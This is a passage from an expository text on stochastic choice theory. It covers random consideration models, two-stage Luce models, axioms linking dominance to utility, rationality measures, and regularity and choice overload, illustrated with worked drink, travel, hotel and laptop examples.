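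p(x, A) = γ(x) × Π (1 − γ(y)), with the product over every y in A that ranks above x, and

p(default, A) = Π (1 − γ(y)), with the product over every y in A.

To choose x, she must notice it and overlook everything better. It doesn't matter whether she notices anything worse.

Suppose Clara ranks wine above beer above soda and notices them with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Menu | Wine | Beer | Soda | Default |
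|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine, beer | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| beer, soda | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| wine, soda | 0.6 | – | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| wine, beer, soda | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Her odds of choosing wine over soda are 0.6 to 0.16, or 3.75, when only those two are available. Adding beer doubles the odds to 7.5, because half the time she notices the beer and no longer takes soda, but beer never stops her from taking wine. In general, an option ranked between two others multiplies the odds of the better one against the worse one by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the middle option's attention probability. An option ranked above both or below both leaves their odds unchanged.

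Adding an option to the menu can even reverse which of two others she chooses more often. If her attention probabilities were 0.3 for wine, 0.5 for beer and 0.8 for soda, she would choose wine 30% of the time and soda 56% when only those two were available. With beer also available, she would still choose wine 30% of the time but soda only 28%.

Regularity holds, because adding an option either leaves the probability of another unchanged or multiplies it by a number below one. The model is also a random utility model. We can suppose that on each occasion Clara is in the mood for each drink independently, with probability γ, and takes the best drink she is in the mood for. Her choices are the same under both interpretations, but Manzini and Mariotti observe that her reaction to a mistake would differ. When she orders soda and the waiter brings beer, she is pleased if she had overlooked the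 beer and annoyed if she was not in the mood for it.

### The two axioms

The axioms concern how removing one option affects the probability of choosing another. In Manzini and Mariotti (2014), *Supplement to “Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets”*, they take the following form, where A and B are any menus containing both x and y.

- *i-Asymmetry*: if p(x, A without y) / p(x, A) ≠ 1, then p(y, A without x) / p(y, A) = 1.
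- *i-Independence*: p(x, A without y) / p(x, A) = p(x, B without y) / p(x, B), and the same equation holds with the default in place of x.

Under i-Asymmetry, if y affects x, then x cannot affect y. Under i-Independence, y has the same proportional effect on x in every menu. For Clara, removing wine multiplies the probability of soda by 2.5, whether the menu has three options (0.08 to 0.2) or two (0.16 to 0.4). Removing soda never affects the probability of wine.

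Every random consideration model satisfies both axioms, because removing y multiplies the probability of x by 1/(1 − γ(y)) if y ranks above x and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Removing y always multiplies the probability of the default by 1/(1 − γ(y)).

For the converse, assume that the axioms hold and that the person chooses each option and the default with positive probability from every non-empty menu. Let γ(x) be the probability that she chooses x when it is the only option. She takes the default with probability one when the menu is empty, and adding y to the empty menu multiplies this probability by 1 − γ(y). By i-Independence, adding y to any other menu multiplies the default's probability by the same factor, which gives the formula for the default.

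Now consider a pair {x, y}. By i-Asymmetry, at least one of the two, say x, has the same probability in the pair as it has alone. Since the probabilities add up to one, the probability of y must be

1 − γ(x) − (1 − γ(x))(1 − γ(y)) = γ(y)(1 − γ(x)).

So x affects y but y does not affect x, and we rank x above y. i-Independence implies that these effects are the same in every menu. We get the formula for p(x, A) by starting with x alone and adding the other options one at a time.

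The ranking also has no cycles, so it is transitive. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, the probabilities of the three options and the default would add up to 1 − γ(x)γ(y)γ(z), which is less than 1.

The proof does not assume regularity. One of the five axioms in Manzini and Mariotti's 2012 draft implies regularity, but i-Independence alone does not. Suppose someone chooses wine with probability 0.5 when beer is available and 0.4 when it is not, and beer with probability 0.2 when wine is available and 0.5 when it is not. These choices violate regularity because adding beer makes wine more likely to be chosen. They belong to a family of examples in Manzini and Mariotti that satisfy i-Independence but not i-Asymmetry.

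### Recovering preference and attention

We can recover the ranking by removing options. If Clara's probability of choosing wine is the same with and without soda, she ranks wine above soda. She may often choose an inferior drink because she notices it more, so we can't reliably infer her ranking from how often she chooses each drink. In the Luce models, by contrast, a person who sometimes chooses each of two options from the same menu chooses the one with higher utility more often.

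The simplest way to find an attention probability is to offer the option alone. If we have data only on pairs, we can use the frequency of the default. For any three options x, y and z,

γ(x) = 1 − √[p(default, {x, y}) × p(default, {x, z}) / p(default, {y, z})].

For wine, this is 1 − √(0.2 × 0.24 / 0.3) = 0.6.

A shop may have no record of customers who leave without buying anything. Manzini and Mariotti describe a variant without a default, in which a person who notices nothing looks again until she notices something. This divides each probability by 1 − Π(1 − γ(y)), with the product over the whole menu. They left open the problem of finding axioms for this variant, and Horan (2018) solved it in *Random Consideration and Choice*. One of his axioms requires that, among any three options, exactly one affects the odds between the other two.

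Horan shows that dropping the default loses no information about the ranking or the attention probabilities when there are at least three options. In Clara's case, beer is the only drink that affects the odds between the other two, so it must be in the middle of her ranking. Adding beer doubles the odds of wine against soda, so wine is at the top and γ(beer) = 0.5. Her odds of 3 to 1 for wine against beer then give γ(wine) = 0.6, and her odds of 5 to 2 for beer against soda give γ(soda) = 0.4. These values imply that she would notice nothing on the full menu 12% of the time. With only two options, we can't recover the ranking or the attention probabilities, because many attention probabilities, under either ranking, would give the same odds.

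### Attention that depends on the menu

All these inferences assume that each option's attention probability is the same in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti show that if it could vary freely, any positive choice probabilities would fit any ranking. Given a ranking, we could set the attention probability of x in menu A to the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing nothing better than x. They defend the assumption with a study by van Nierop and colleagues, which found at most weak correlations between the brands that shoppers consider, though experiments test the model more directly.

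Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, allow attention to be correlated without allowing it to vary freely. They mainly have in mind products that may be out of stock, but the same model describes attention. Each set B of options, including the empty set, has a fixed weight π(B). From menu A, the person considers the set B with probability

π(B) / Σ π(C), where the sum runs over every set C contained in A,

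and takes the best option in it, or the default if it is empty.

Suppose the weights are 1 for the empty set, 1 for beer alone, 1 for soda alone and 3 for both together. If the menu contains only beer, the person considers it half the time. If soda is also available, she considers beer with probability (1 + 3)/6, or two thirds. If she ranks beer above soda, adding soda makes her more likely to choose beer. The model can therefore violate regularity, so it is not a random utility model. But the default always becomes less likely when the menu grows, because its probability is π(∅) divided by a total that grows with the menu.

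The model reduces to Manzini and Mariotti's if the person notices each option independently and π(B) is the probability that she notices exactly the options in B when everything is available. Regularity can fail only because she sees the menu before drawing a set of options. If she instead drew a set from all possible options and then crossed out those not on the menu, the result would be a random utility model. In *Supplement to “Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility”*, Brady and Rehbeck (2016) reject this alternative partly because the chance that a product is out of stock should not depend on products that the shop does not offer.

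### Comparison with the two-stage Luce model

| | Two-stage Luce model | Manzini and Mariotti's 2014 model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | removes the same dominated options every time | notices each option at random |
| Second stage | random, by Luce's rule | deterministic, by a ranking |
| Probability zero | whenever an available option dominates | never |
| Odds between two options | fixed wherever both survive | changed by options ranked between them |
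| Regularity | may fail | always holds |
| What choices identify | dominance, and utility ratios among linked options | the whole ranking and every γ |

The models differ in how inferior options affect better ones. Under Luce's rule, adding beer makes Alice less likely to choose wine, although she likes wine more. Manzini and Mariotti consider this a serious departure from rational choice, in which adding a worse option should not affect the choice of a better one. Clara chooses wine with probability 0.6 from every menu that contains it and at least one other drink. In the two-stage Luce model, adding a worse option leaves the probability of choosing a better one unchanged only when the worse option is dominated.

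The models also differ on the red-bus example. Suppose a commuter notices his car, a red bus and a blue bus with probability one half each, is indifferent between the buses, and is equally likely to take either if he notices both. If he prefers the car, he drives half the time however many buses there are, as Debreu's critique of Luce's rule suggests he should. If he prefers the buses, adding the red bus to a choice between the car and the blue bus cuts his probability of driving from 1/4 to 1/8. It also raises the odds of the blue bus against the car from 2 to 3, whereas the usual prediction is that they fall. Manzini and Mariotti conclude that the right answer depends on how the commuter chooses. In the two-stage Luce model, adding the red bus leaves these odds unchanged as long as he sometimes chooses each option.

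Random attention can also produce cycles in how often a person chooses each option, even when their underlying ranking is transitive. If Clara noticed wine with probability 4/9, beer with probability 1/2 and soda with probability 9/10, she would choose wine more often than beer (0.44 against 0.28), beer more often than soda (0.5 against 0.45), and soda more often than wine (0.5 against 0.44). No two-stage Luce model can produce this cycle, because all three drinks would be comparable and their odds would have to satisfy the Product rule.

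Without the default, no choices among three or more options fit both models. Every option has a positive probability in Manzini and Mariotti's model, so a two-stage Luce model could fit only if no option dominated another. It would then reduce to Luce's rule and satisfy IIA. But in Manzini and Mariotti's model, adding the middle-ranked of any three options always changes the odds between the other two, which violates IIA.

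The models can overlap if we allow attention probabilities of one, which Manzini and Mariotti exclude. Suppose Alice ranks beer above wine above soda. She notices beer with probability 0.4, wine every time and soda half the time, and looks again if she notices nothing. She then chooses wine over beer with probability 0.6, beer over soda with probability 4/7, and always wine over soda. From all three, she chooses wine with probability 0.6, beer with probability 0.4 and never soda. These are also her probabilities in the two-stage Luce model with utilities of 6 for wine, 4 for beer and 3 for soda. In the attention model, however, beer is her favourite drink, and she chooses wine more often only because she often overlooks the beer.

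## Whether dominance must agree with utility

The threshold models link dominance closely to utility, while the two-stage Luce model does not link them. Some cases count against each extreme, and Horan describes several intermediate positions.

### Two trips and a discount

Dan cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, so he tosses a coin. A travel agent then offers him the same trip to Paris for one dollar less. Dan always takes the discounted Paris trip over the full-price one. But a dollar does not help him decide between Paris and Rome, so he still tosses a coin between Rome and the discounted trip.

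The story comes from *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, which adapts it from Amos Tversky's 1972 work. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the idea to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. In a version by L. J. Savage, a child hesitates between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still hesitates between the pony and either bicycle, but immediately picks the better bicycle over the first.

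The two-stage Luce model fits Dan's choices if all three trips have a utility of 1, discounted Paris dominates full-price Paris, and Rome neither dominates nor is dominated by either Paris trip. Offered all three, he eliminates full-price Paris and chooses between the other two with equal probability. The utilities have to be equal because, when he is offered Rome and one of the Paris trips, he is equally likely to choose either. So discounted Paris dominates full-price Paris even though the two have the same utility.

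Neither threshold model can fit these choices, because both require Luce transitivity. Dan always takes discounted Paris over full-price Paris and takes full-price Paris over Rome half the time, so under Luce transitivity he would always take discounted Paris over Rome.

The problem remains even if Dan's choices aren't evenly split. If he chose full-price Paris over Rome 60% of the time, Luce transitivity would still require him to choose discounted Paris over Rome every time. If he chose Rome over discounted Paris 60% of the time, he would have to choose Rome over full-price Paris every time. The threshold models can describe his indecision only if Rome's utility lies strictly between the utilities of the two Paris trips, which differ in price by a dollar.

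Now suppose the agent takes a dollar off Rome as well. Dan discards each full-price trip when its discounted version is available, but no trip to one city dominates a trip to the other. Like the fruit baskets and the raffle tickets, the four trips do not even form an interval order. The two-stage model still fits Dan's choices if all four trips have equal utility. Horan uses this pattern to show that a two-stage Luce model can violate Luce transitivity.

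Experiments show a milder form of the pattern. He and Natenzon describe a 2012 study by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, who gave 21 Caltech students choices between simple lotteries. For each student, the researchers found a risky lottery and a safer one that the student was about equally likely to choose. When another lottery was clearly better than the safer one, students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. When another lottery was clearly worse than the safer one, students chose the safer one over it 96% of the time, but chose the risky one over it only 67% of the time.

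A two-stage Luce model fits these figures if we treat the rare choices of the clearly worse lottery as slips. The two original lotteries each have a utility of 1, the better lottery about 3.5 and the worse lottery about 0.5. Every dominating lottery has a higher utility than the one it dominates, but Luce transitivity fails because the better lottery is not always chosen over the risky one. If we instead treat the 95% as a true choice probability, no lottery in the first comparison dominates another. The Product rule then requires the better lottery to be chosen over the risky one 95% of the time, so even the general Luce model does not fit.

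### When the discarded option has the higher utility

A consultant's firm does not let her book a hotel if a cheaper one in the same district has rooms. The Grand and the Inn are both near the station, and the Inn is cheaper. The Harbour is across town. Her utilities are 100 for the Grand, 10 for the Harbour and 1 for the Inn.

She chooses the Grand over the Harbour ten times in eleven, and the Harbour over the Inn ten times in eleven, but always the Inn over the Grand. If all three have rooms, the Inn eliminates the Grand, and she then chooses the Inn only one time in eleven. These choices fit the two-stage Luce model, because being cheaper and in the same district is a strict partial order. But they violate even *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if she chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time.

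The firm's rule explains this cycle. Without a rule of this kind, it is hard to see why a person would discard the Grand because of a hotel with a hundredth of its utility.

### What the utilities measure

Whether this is a problem for the two-stage model depends on what the utilities represent. If they measure how much the consultant values each hotel, the first stage discards a hotel she values highly in favour of one she hardly values. If they only describe how often she picks each option when she has no settled preference, there is no reason for dominance to agree with them.

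A theorem supports the second view. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, prove that every two-stage Luce model is consistent with a single transitive preference, which may be incomplete. A person sometimes chooses an option from a menu exactly when she prefers nothing else in the menu to it. This holds for any utilities, because the preference comes from dominance alone. Echenique and Saito, who also mention incomplete preferences, say only that dominance may "sometimes" depend on utility.

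On this account, Dan is undecided rather than indifferent between full-price Paris and Rome. Ok and Tserenjigmid count a person as indifferent between two options only if the person ranks them the same way against every other option. Dan prefers discounted Paris to full-price Paris but not to Rome, so he cannot be indifferent between full-price Paris and Rome.

However, the theorem uses only the distinction between zero and positive probabilities. Ok and Tserenjigmid themselves doubt that someone who chooses one option over another 99 times in 100 lacks a preference between them. The consultant chooses the Grand ten times in eleven, which is less extreme but still looks more like a preference than indecision. If her choice frequencies are any evidence of what she prefers, they conflict with the preference that the theorem assigns to her.

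Horan interprets the first stage as deliberate inattention. This suggests that dominance and utility are connected, because the consultant would have little reason to ignore the Grand and consider the Inn.

The threshold models also make it easier to explain both stages with one complete ranking. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a person who usually chooses the best option but occasionally tries others, lower-ranked ones no more often than higher-ranked ones. Echenique and Saito's threshold model always fits this description, with options ranked by utility, but a two-stage Luce model may not, even if every dominating option has higher utility than the options it dominates.

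The counterexample has five options, a to e, in decreasing order of utility. Option a dominates c and e, c dominates e, and b dominates d. In every other pair, neither option dominates the other. The person chooses c over d more often than not, but if a is also available she never chooses c and sometimes chooses d. Neither can rank above the other, so they must tie. She also chooses d over e more often than not, but if b is also available she never chooses d and sometimes chooses e, so d and e must tie as well. But then c and e tie, which is impossible because she always chooses c over e.

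### Horan's degrees of agreement

Horan defines three links between dominance and utility, all of which represent dominance by intervals, as in the threshold model. Here, one interval is higher than another if neither of its ends is lower and at least one is higher.

- Dominance is *strongly based* on utility if each option's interval contains its utility and the intervals have the same order as the utilities. This is Horan's threshold model.
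- It is *based* on utility if each interval contains the option's utility and an option with a higher interval always has a higher utility. One interval may now lie inside another.
- It is *weakly based* on utility if each interval contains the option's utility, with no condition on their order.

The buyer with the unlabelled bottle of cider, whom the threshold model excludes, shows the difference between the first two conditions. If each cider's utility is the midpoint of its interval, this buyer's dominance relation is based on utility but not strongly based on it.

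The axiom for the weakest link is *Weak Consistency*. It requires that if z₁ dominates zₙ, then for every chain z₁, z₂, …, zₙ in which neighbours are comparable,

r(z₁, z₂) × r(z₂, z₃) × … × r(zₙ₋₁, zₙ) > 1,

where r(x, y) is again the odds of x against y in the pair. In a two-stage Luce model this product is u(z₁)/u(zₙ), so a dominating option must have the higher utility whenever a chain links the two. If no chain links them, their utilities have no common scale.

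Horan illustrates the axiom with the counterexample to Luce's conjecture, in which beer has utility 3, wine 2 and soda 1, and only wine dominates soda. The odds are 2 to 3 for wine against beer and 3 to 1 for beer against soda. Their product is 2/3 × 3 = 2, so Weak Consistency holds.

The example fails Luce transitivity because wine dominates soda and beer does not, which puts wine indirectly above beer even though beer has the higher utility. Horan concludes that dominance here is only weakly based on utility. This is correct if no interval may lie inside another. Beer's interval must overlap soda's or lie below it, while wine's lies entirely above soda's, so beer's interval starts lower than wine's. Without nesting, it must also end no higher, which makes wine's interval the higher one. But the definition of "based" allows nesting, and the intervals [1, 4] for beer, [1.5, 2.5] for wine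 and [0.5, 1.25] for soda satisfy the definition.

Horan's stronger axioms use indirect comparisons like this one. An option x is indirectly above y if x dominates some option comparable to y, or if some option comparable to x dominates y. *Strong Consistency* requires the product of the odds along any chain from x to y to exceed 1 whenever x is indirectly above y. *Moderate Consistency* requires this only if y is not also indirectly above x. Given the Choice Axiom, Strong Consistency is equivalent to Luce transitivity.

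The ciders satisfy Moderate Consistency but not Strong Consistency. The middle cider dominates the worst one, which is comparable to the unlabelled bottle, so the middle cider is indirectly above the bottle. But the bottle is comparable to the best cider, which dominates the middle one, so the bottle is also indirectly above the middle cider. Strong Consistency would require the middle cider and the bottle each to have a higher utility than the other.

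The table lists axioms that guarantee each link when combined with the full Choice Axiom. The interval-order condition is the one defined earlier, applied to the dominance revealed by choices from pairs.

| Link to utility | Type of dominance | Additional axioms |
|---|---|---|
| strongly based | semiorder | Luce transitivity |
| based | interval order | interval-order condition, Moderate Consistency |
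| weakly based | interval order | interval-order condition, Weak Consistency |
| dominating options have higher utility | strict partial order | Quadruple Product rule, Weak Consistency |
| none | strict partial order | Quadruple Product rule |

Dan's choices narrowly violate Weak Consistency. The chain from discounted Paris through Rome to full-price Paris gives 1 × 1 = 1, and the axiom requires more than 1. If the dollar discount raised his probability of choosing Paris over Rome from 50% to 50.1%, he would satisfy it. Moderate stochastic transitivity, in He and Natenzon's version, likewise requires discounted Paris to beat Rome more than half the time. They note that no finite amount of data could distinguish their version from one that also allows exactly half.

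Dan's exact coin toss is therefore a weak objection to Weak Consistency, though his indecision is a strong objection to the threshold models. With discounts on both trips, he belongs in the fourth row of the table if each dollar makes even a tiny difference. The consultant is much further from satisfying the axiom. The chain from the Inn through the Harbour to the Grand gives 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100.

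McCausland's model of consumer demand makes a slightly weaker assumption that covers both versions of Dan. As Horan presents it, a bundle that dominates another has at least as much utility.

### A test of rationality

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, also by Ok and Tserenjigmid, gives another reason for wanting dominance to agree with utility. It compares stochastic choice functions by how far they resemble the maximisation of a preference. For any number λ above 0 and up to 1, let

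C_λ(A) = {x in A : p(x, A) ≥ λ × p(y, A) for every y in A}.

This set contains every option that the person chooses from the menu at least λ times as often as her favourite. If λ is 1, it contains only the favourite, or all the favourites if several tie. If λ is small enough, it contains every option she ever chooses. Peter Fishburn introduced these sets in 1978.

Her choices are *λ-rational* if some transitive preference, possibly incomplete, has C_λ(A) as its set of maximal options in every menu A, meaning the options to which she prefers nothing else in A. This is the case exactly when three conditions hold:

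- an option in C_λ of a menu is also in C_λ of every smaller menu that contains it;
- an option in C_λ of every pair it forms with another option in a menu is in C_λ of that menu;
- if C_λ selects only x from {x, y} and only y from {y, z}, it selects only x from {x, z}.

Ok and Tserenjigmid do not pick a single λ, because no value suits every case. If someone chooses x over y 99% of the time, it seems reasonable to treat choosing y as a mistake, but not if she chooses x only 51% of the time. They count one stochastic choice function as at least as rational as another if it passes the test at every λ where the other does. A function is *maximally rational* if it passes at every λ and *minimally rational* if it passes at none. They also use the proportion of λ values at which a function passes as an index of its rationality between 0 and 1.

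Alice, with her usual utilities of 6 for wine, 4 for beer and 3 for soda, passes the test at every λ. At λ = 1, she counts as preferring wine to beer and beer to soda. At λ = 0.7, she counts as preferring wine to both other drinks and as having no preference between beer and soda. At λ = 0.6, the only preference left is for wine over soda.

This is an instance of a general result. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* calls a two-stage Luce model *proper* if u(x) > u(y) whenever x dominates y, and proves that every proper two-stage Luce model is maximally rational.

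To see why, fix λ and say that x beats y if x ≫ y or λu(x) > u(y). Then C_λ(A) contains exactly the options in A that nothing in A beats. An option in C_λ(A) must survive the first stage and have at least λ times the utility of every other survivor. Comparing it with the discarded options too adds no restriction, because each of those is dominated by a survivor with higher utility.

The relation "beats" is a strict partial order. Nothing beats itself, since λ is at most 1. To show transitivity, suppose x beats y and y beats z. If x ≫ y and y ≫ z, then x ≫ z. If x ≫ y and λu(y) > u(z), then u(x) > u(y), so λu(x) > u(z). If λu(x) > u(y) and y ≫ z, then u(y) > u(z), so again λu(x) > u(z). If λu(x) > u(y) and λu(y) > u(z), then λu(x) > u(y) ≥ λu(y) > u(z). In every case x beats z, so C_λ maximises a transitive preference.

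The consultant's model is not proper. When λ is above 1/10, C_λ selects only the Grand from the Grand and the Harbour, only the Harbour from the Harbour and the Inn, and only the Inn from the Inn and the Grand. No transitive preference produces these choices, so she passes the test only when λ is at most 1/10, and her index is 0.1. However, no two-stage Luce model is minimally rational, because when λ is small enough, C_λ contains exactly the undominated options, and dominance itself serves as the preference.

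Properness is sufficient for maximal rationality but not necessary, since Dan is maximally rational even though his equal utilities are not proper. The proof above still works if a dominating option has at least as much utility as the option it dominates. This weaker condition is necessary whenever some third option is comparable to both. Suppose x dominates y, z is comparable to both, and u(y) > u(x). Maximally rational choices among any options a, b and c satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity whenever the person chooses a over b and b over c more than half the time.

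- If u(z) > u(x), the person chooses z over x more than half the time and always chooses x over y. She must therefore choose z over y at least as often as z over x. But y has more utility than x, so she chooses z over y less often.
- If u(z) ≤ u(x), she always chooses x over y and chooses y over z more than half the time. She must therefore choose x over z at least as often as y over z. But x has less utility than y, so she chooses x over z less often.

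The test therefore supports requiring dominance to agree with the order of utilities, but not the threshold models' stronger requirement that dominance depend on the size of the utility gap. This result holds because the test allows incomplete preferences. If the preference had to be complete, Dan would fail the test at every λ and count as minimally rational, which Ok and Tserenjigmid call absurd.

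General Luce models can fail at every λ even with incomplete preferences, as with the diner who takes frog's legs as a sign of a good restaurant. Steak is one of his two favourites from the menu of three, so it is in C_λ of that menu for every λ, but he never chooses steak when the only options are steak and chicken.

Some random utility models do as badly on the test. Suppose Alice ranks wine first, beer second and soda third on seven evenings out of ten, and reverses this ranking on the other three. She sometimes chooses beer when the only alternative is wine or soda, but never when all three drinks are available. Her odds of choosing beer over wine are 3 to 7, so she fails the test whenever λ is at most 3/7. If each ranking applied on half the evenings, she would choose beer half the time from either pair and fail at every λ. Ok and Tserenjigmid compare this case to a politician who is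 equally likely to speak as a staunch Republican or an astute socialist each time. They apply the verdict only to individuals, because the same frequencies in a population could come from people who each have a stable ranking.

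## When adding an option makes another more likely to be chosen

In a random utility model, adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. In the two-stage Luce model it can, as Echenique and Saito point out, so the two-stage model is not a random utility model. *Assortment and Price Optimization Under the Two-Stage Luce model* gives an example that needs only the threshold model with one constant α.

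Suppose α is 0.4 and a shop can stock four laptops with utilities 5, 4, 3 and 3. The first laptop dominates the two weakest, because 5 is more than 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. It does not dominate the second, because 5 is less than 1.4 × 4 = 5.6. No other laptop dominates anything. If the shop stocks only the last three, a customer chooses the second laptop with probability 4/10. If the shop adds the first laptop, she discards the two weakest, and the probability that she chooses the second rises to 4/9. In the original version, she can also leave without buying, an option with utility 1 that she never discards, so the probability rises from 4/11 to 4/10 instead.

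The second laptop gains because the new one adds 5 to the survivors' total utility but removes 6. In general, adding an option w to a menu changes nothing if an option already there dominates w. Otherwise w survives, and any survivors that it dominates drop out. The other survivors become more likely exactly when the options that dropped out had more total utility than w. Their probabilities all rise by the same factor, here 10/9, because adding w doesn't change the odds between them.

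The gain can be much larger than this. In the example of the 401 cups of coffee, each cup has 1.01 times the utility of the next and the threshold 1+α is 1.65. If the menu contains the 40th cup and the 52nd to the 90th, none of these dominates another, and the drinker chooses the 40th about 3% of the time. Adding the first cup raises this to 40%, because the first cup dominates all the others on the menu except the 40th.

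### Why the threshold models need four options

In both threshold models, an option has higher utility than anything it dominates. If adding w eliminates only one survivor, the total utility of the survivors goes up and the remaining options become less likely. So to make another option more likely, w must eliminate at least two options and leave at least one, which requires at least four options, including w. The same is true when several options are added at once, because we can add them one at a time, and the probability would have to rise at some step. The same proof works for every two-stage Luce model in which a dominating option has at least as much utility as the options it dominates.

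With a constant α, four options are enough only if α is below 1. Each option that w eliminates has a utility below u(w)/(1+α), so w must eliminate more than 1+α options for their total utility to exceed u(w). If α is 1, for example, w must eliminate at least three.

In the threshold models, the added option w must also have higher utility than every option that survived before it was added. Suppose w eliminates y, and some remaining option x has at least as much utility as w. Luce transitivity then implies that x dominates y, so y would already have been eliminated before w was added. The options that gain are therefore less likely to be chosen than w, so each ends up with a probability below one half.

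Three options are enough to produce this effect if an option can dominate another with higher utility. Suppose three options have utilities 1, 5 and 1, and the third dominates the second. The person chooses the first option over the second with probability 1/6. Adding the third eliminates the second and raises the probability of the first to 1/2. The effect is larger for the consultant whose firm makes her take the cheaper of two hotels in the same district. She chooses the Harbour over the Grand with probability 1/11, but adding the Inn eliminates the Grand and raises the probability of the Harbour to 10/11.

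### First stages that guarantee regularity

In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, Daniele Caliari and Henrik Petri ask which first stages are compatible with regularity. They begin with the general Luce model, where the first stage can be anything, and prove that regularity holds for every assignment of utilities if and only if the first stage meets two conditions from Amartya Sen:

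- *Property α*: an option that survives in a menu also survives in every smaller menu that contains it.
- *Property β*: if two options both survive in a menu, then in any larger menu either both survive or neither does.

Together, these conditions are equivalent to exclusion by rank. If property α fails, some option's probability rises from zero when the menu grows. If property β fails, two options x and y both survive in a smaller menu, but only x survives in a larger one. If y's utility is high enough, x's probability rises when y is eliminated. Alice's first stage violates property β because beer and soda both survive as a pair, but adding wine eliminates soda and not beer. If soda had a utility of 96 instead of 3, adding wine would raise her probability of choosing beer from 4/100 to 4/10.

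That example depends on giving a huge utility to an option that Alice discards. Caliari and Petri therefore turn to their General Threshold-Luce Model, which requires the utilities to be *aligned* with the first stage, meaning that every option a person keeps from a menu has higher utility than every option she discards from it.

Within this class, some aligned utilities satisfy regularity if and only if the first stage is *path independent*:

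c(A ∪ B) = c(c(A) ∪ c(B)) for all menus A and B.

If an employer's shortlisting is path independent, she can split a pile of applications in two, shortlist from each half, then shortlist from the combined lists, and get the same result as shortlisting from the whole pile at once. Path independence is equivalent to property α and the *Outcast condition* holding together. The Outcast condition says that removing discarded options from a menu does not change which options survive. Any first stage based on a strict partial order meets both conditions.

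Regularity requires them. If x survives in B, its probability there is positive, so by regularity it is also positive in every subset of B that contains x. x therefore survives in those subsets too, which is property α. Now suppose A is B with some discarded options removed. By regularity, each of B's survivors is at least as likely to be chosen from A as from B. Their probabilities in B already add up to one, so the survivors and their probabilities must be the same in A.

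For the converse, Caliari and Petri rank the options in an order that agrees with the first stage and give them utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, from lowest to highest, so that each option has more utility than all the lower ones together. If a larger menu eliminates any options that survived in the smaller one, path independence ensures that a new option survives, and alignment ensures that it ranks above all of those options. Its utility is therefore greater than their total. If the four laptops had utilities of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the same dominance relation, adding the first would lower the probability of the second from 4/7 to 4/12. These utilities fit Horan's threshold model, though not one with a constant α.

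Path independence is not enough outside this class. Suppose three judges each add their favourite available option to a shortlist. The first ranks five options a, b, c, d, e; the second ranks them e, d, b, a, c; and the third ranks them a, b, d, e, c.

- From {c, d, e}, the judges shortlist all three. If we add b, they shortlist b and e. For e not to gain, b must have at least as much utility as c and d together.
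- From {a, b, c}, they shortlist a and b. If we add d, they shortlist a and d. For a not to gain, d must have at least as much utility as b.

Both requirements can hold only if c has no utility, but all utilities are positive.

Regularity for all aligned utilities, rather than just some, requires property α and also *property θ*, which says that if a menu and a larger menu containing it share a survivor, the larger one must have at least as many survivors. The laptops violate property θ, because adding the first reduces the number of survivors from three to two and the second survives both times. Aligned utilities can be almost equal, in which case the survivors' total utility is roughly proportional to their number. If that number falls, each option that survives in both menus becomes more likely to be chosen. More unequal utilities make a violation of regularity less likely, because alignment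 gives larger utilities to the options that join the survivors than to those that leave.

When dominance is a strict partial order, property θ rules out only one pattern. In this pattern, w dominates y and z, and every other pair among w, x, y and z is comparable (neither option dominates the other). If the pattern occurs and the utilities are nearly equal, adding w to {x, y, z} makes x more likely to be chosen. If it never occurs, no added option can eliminate two survivors and leave a third, so regularity holds as long as dominating options have higher utility. Ben's four lunch places do not contain the pattern, because no three of them are all comparable to one another. The four fruit baskets do not contain it either.

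### Choice overload

Economists often treat a violation of regularity as a sign of *choice overload*, where having more options leads people to choose badly. The customer in the laptop shop violates regularity but seems to choose better than before, since she now usually buys the best laptop. Caliari and Petri separate the two cases by measuring welfare as the average utility of what the person chooses:

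W(A) = Σ u(x) × p(x, A), where the sum runs over every x in A.

They call a violation welfare-increasing if the larger menu gives at least as much welfare under every aligned utility function, and choice overload otherwise. They prove that, in their General Threshold-Luce Model, choice overload occurs if and only if property α fails.

For example, suppose a diner rules out the most expensive dish on the menu and applies Luce's rule to the rest. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, take this rule from Corbin and Marley. If the menu has dishes at $10 and $20, he always orders the $10 dish, but if the restaurant adds a dish at $30, he sometimes orders the $20 one. This violates property α. Because he always keeps cheaper dishes and discards more expensive ones, alignment gives cheaper dishes higher utility, so the new dish lowers his welfare. The theorem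 therefore counts this as choice overload, although he may be avoiding the most expensive dish because he dislikes looking extravagant, not because three dishes overwhelm him.

Caliari and Petri also compare two explanations of choice overload. In Mira Frick's 2016 model, people distinguish options less well in larger menus, so the threshold grows and an option that a person would discard from a small menu can survive in a larger one. In a 2017 model by Juan Sebastián Lleras and colleagues, people notice a smaller part of larger menus and may miss the best option. Someone who prefers x to y might notice both as a pair but only y when there are three options. She then keeps x and discards y from the pair, but keeps y and discards x from the three. No aligned utilities are consistent with this reversal, so it points to limited attention, while choice overload without a reversal points to poor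 discrimination.

Neither kind of overload can occur in the threshold models of Horan and of Echenique and Saito. Dominance there is a semiorder, and an undominated option stays undominated when other options are removed, so property α holds. Every violation of regularity must then raise welfare. This also follows directly from the utilities, because the newcomer has higher utility than every old survivor, and the dropouts have lower utility than the options that remain. Adding a new highest value and removing the lowest ones both raise the average. In the laptop shop, welfare rises from 3.4 to about 4.6.

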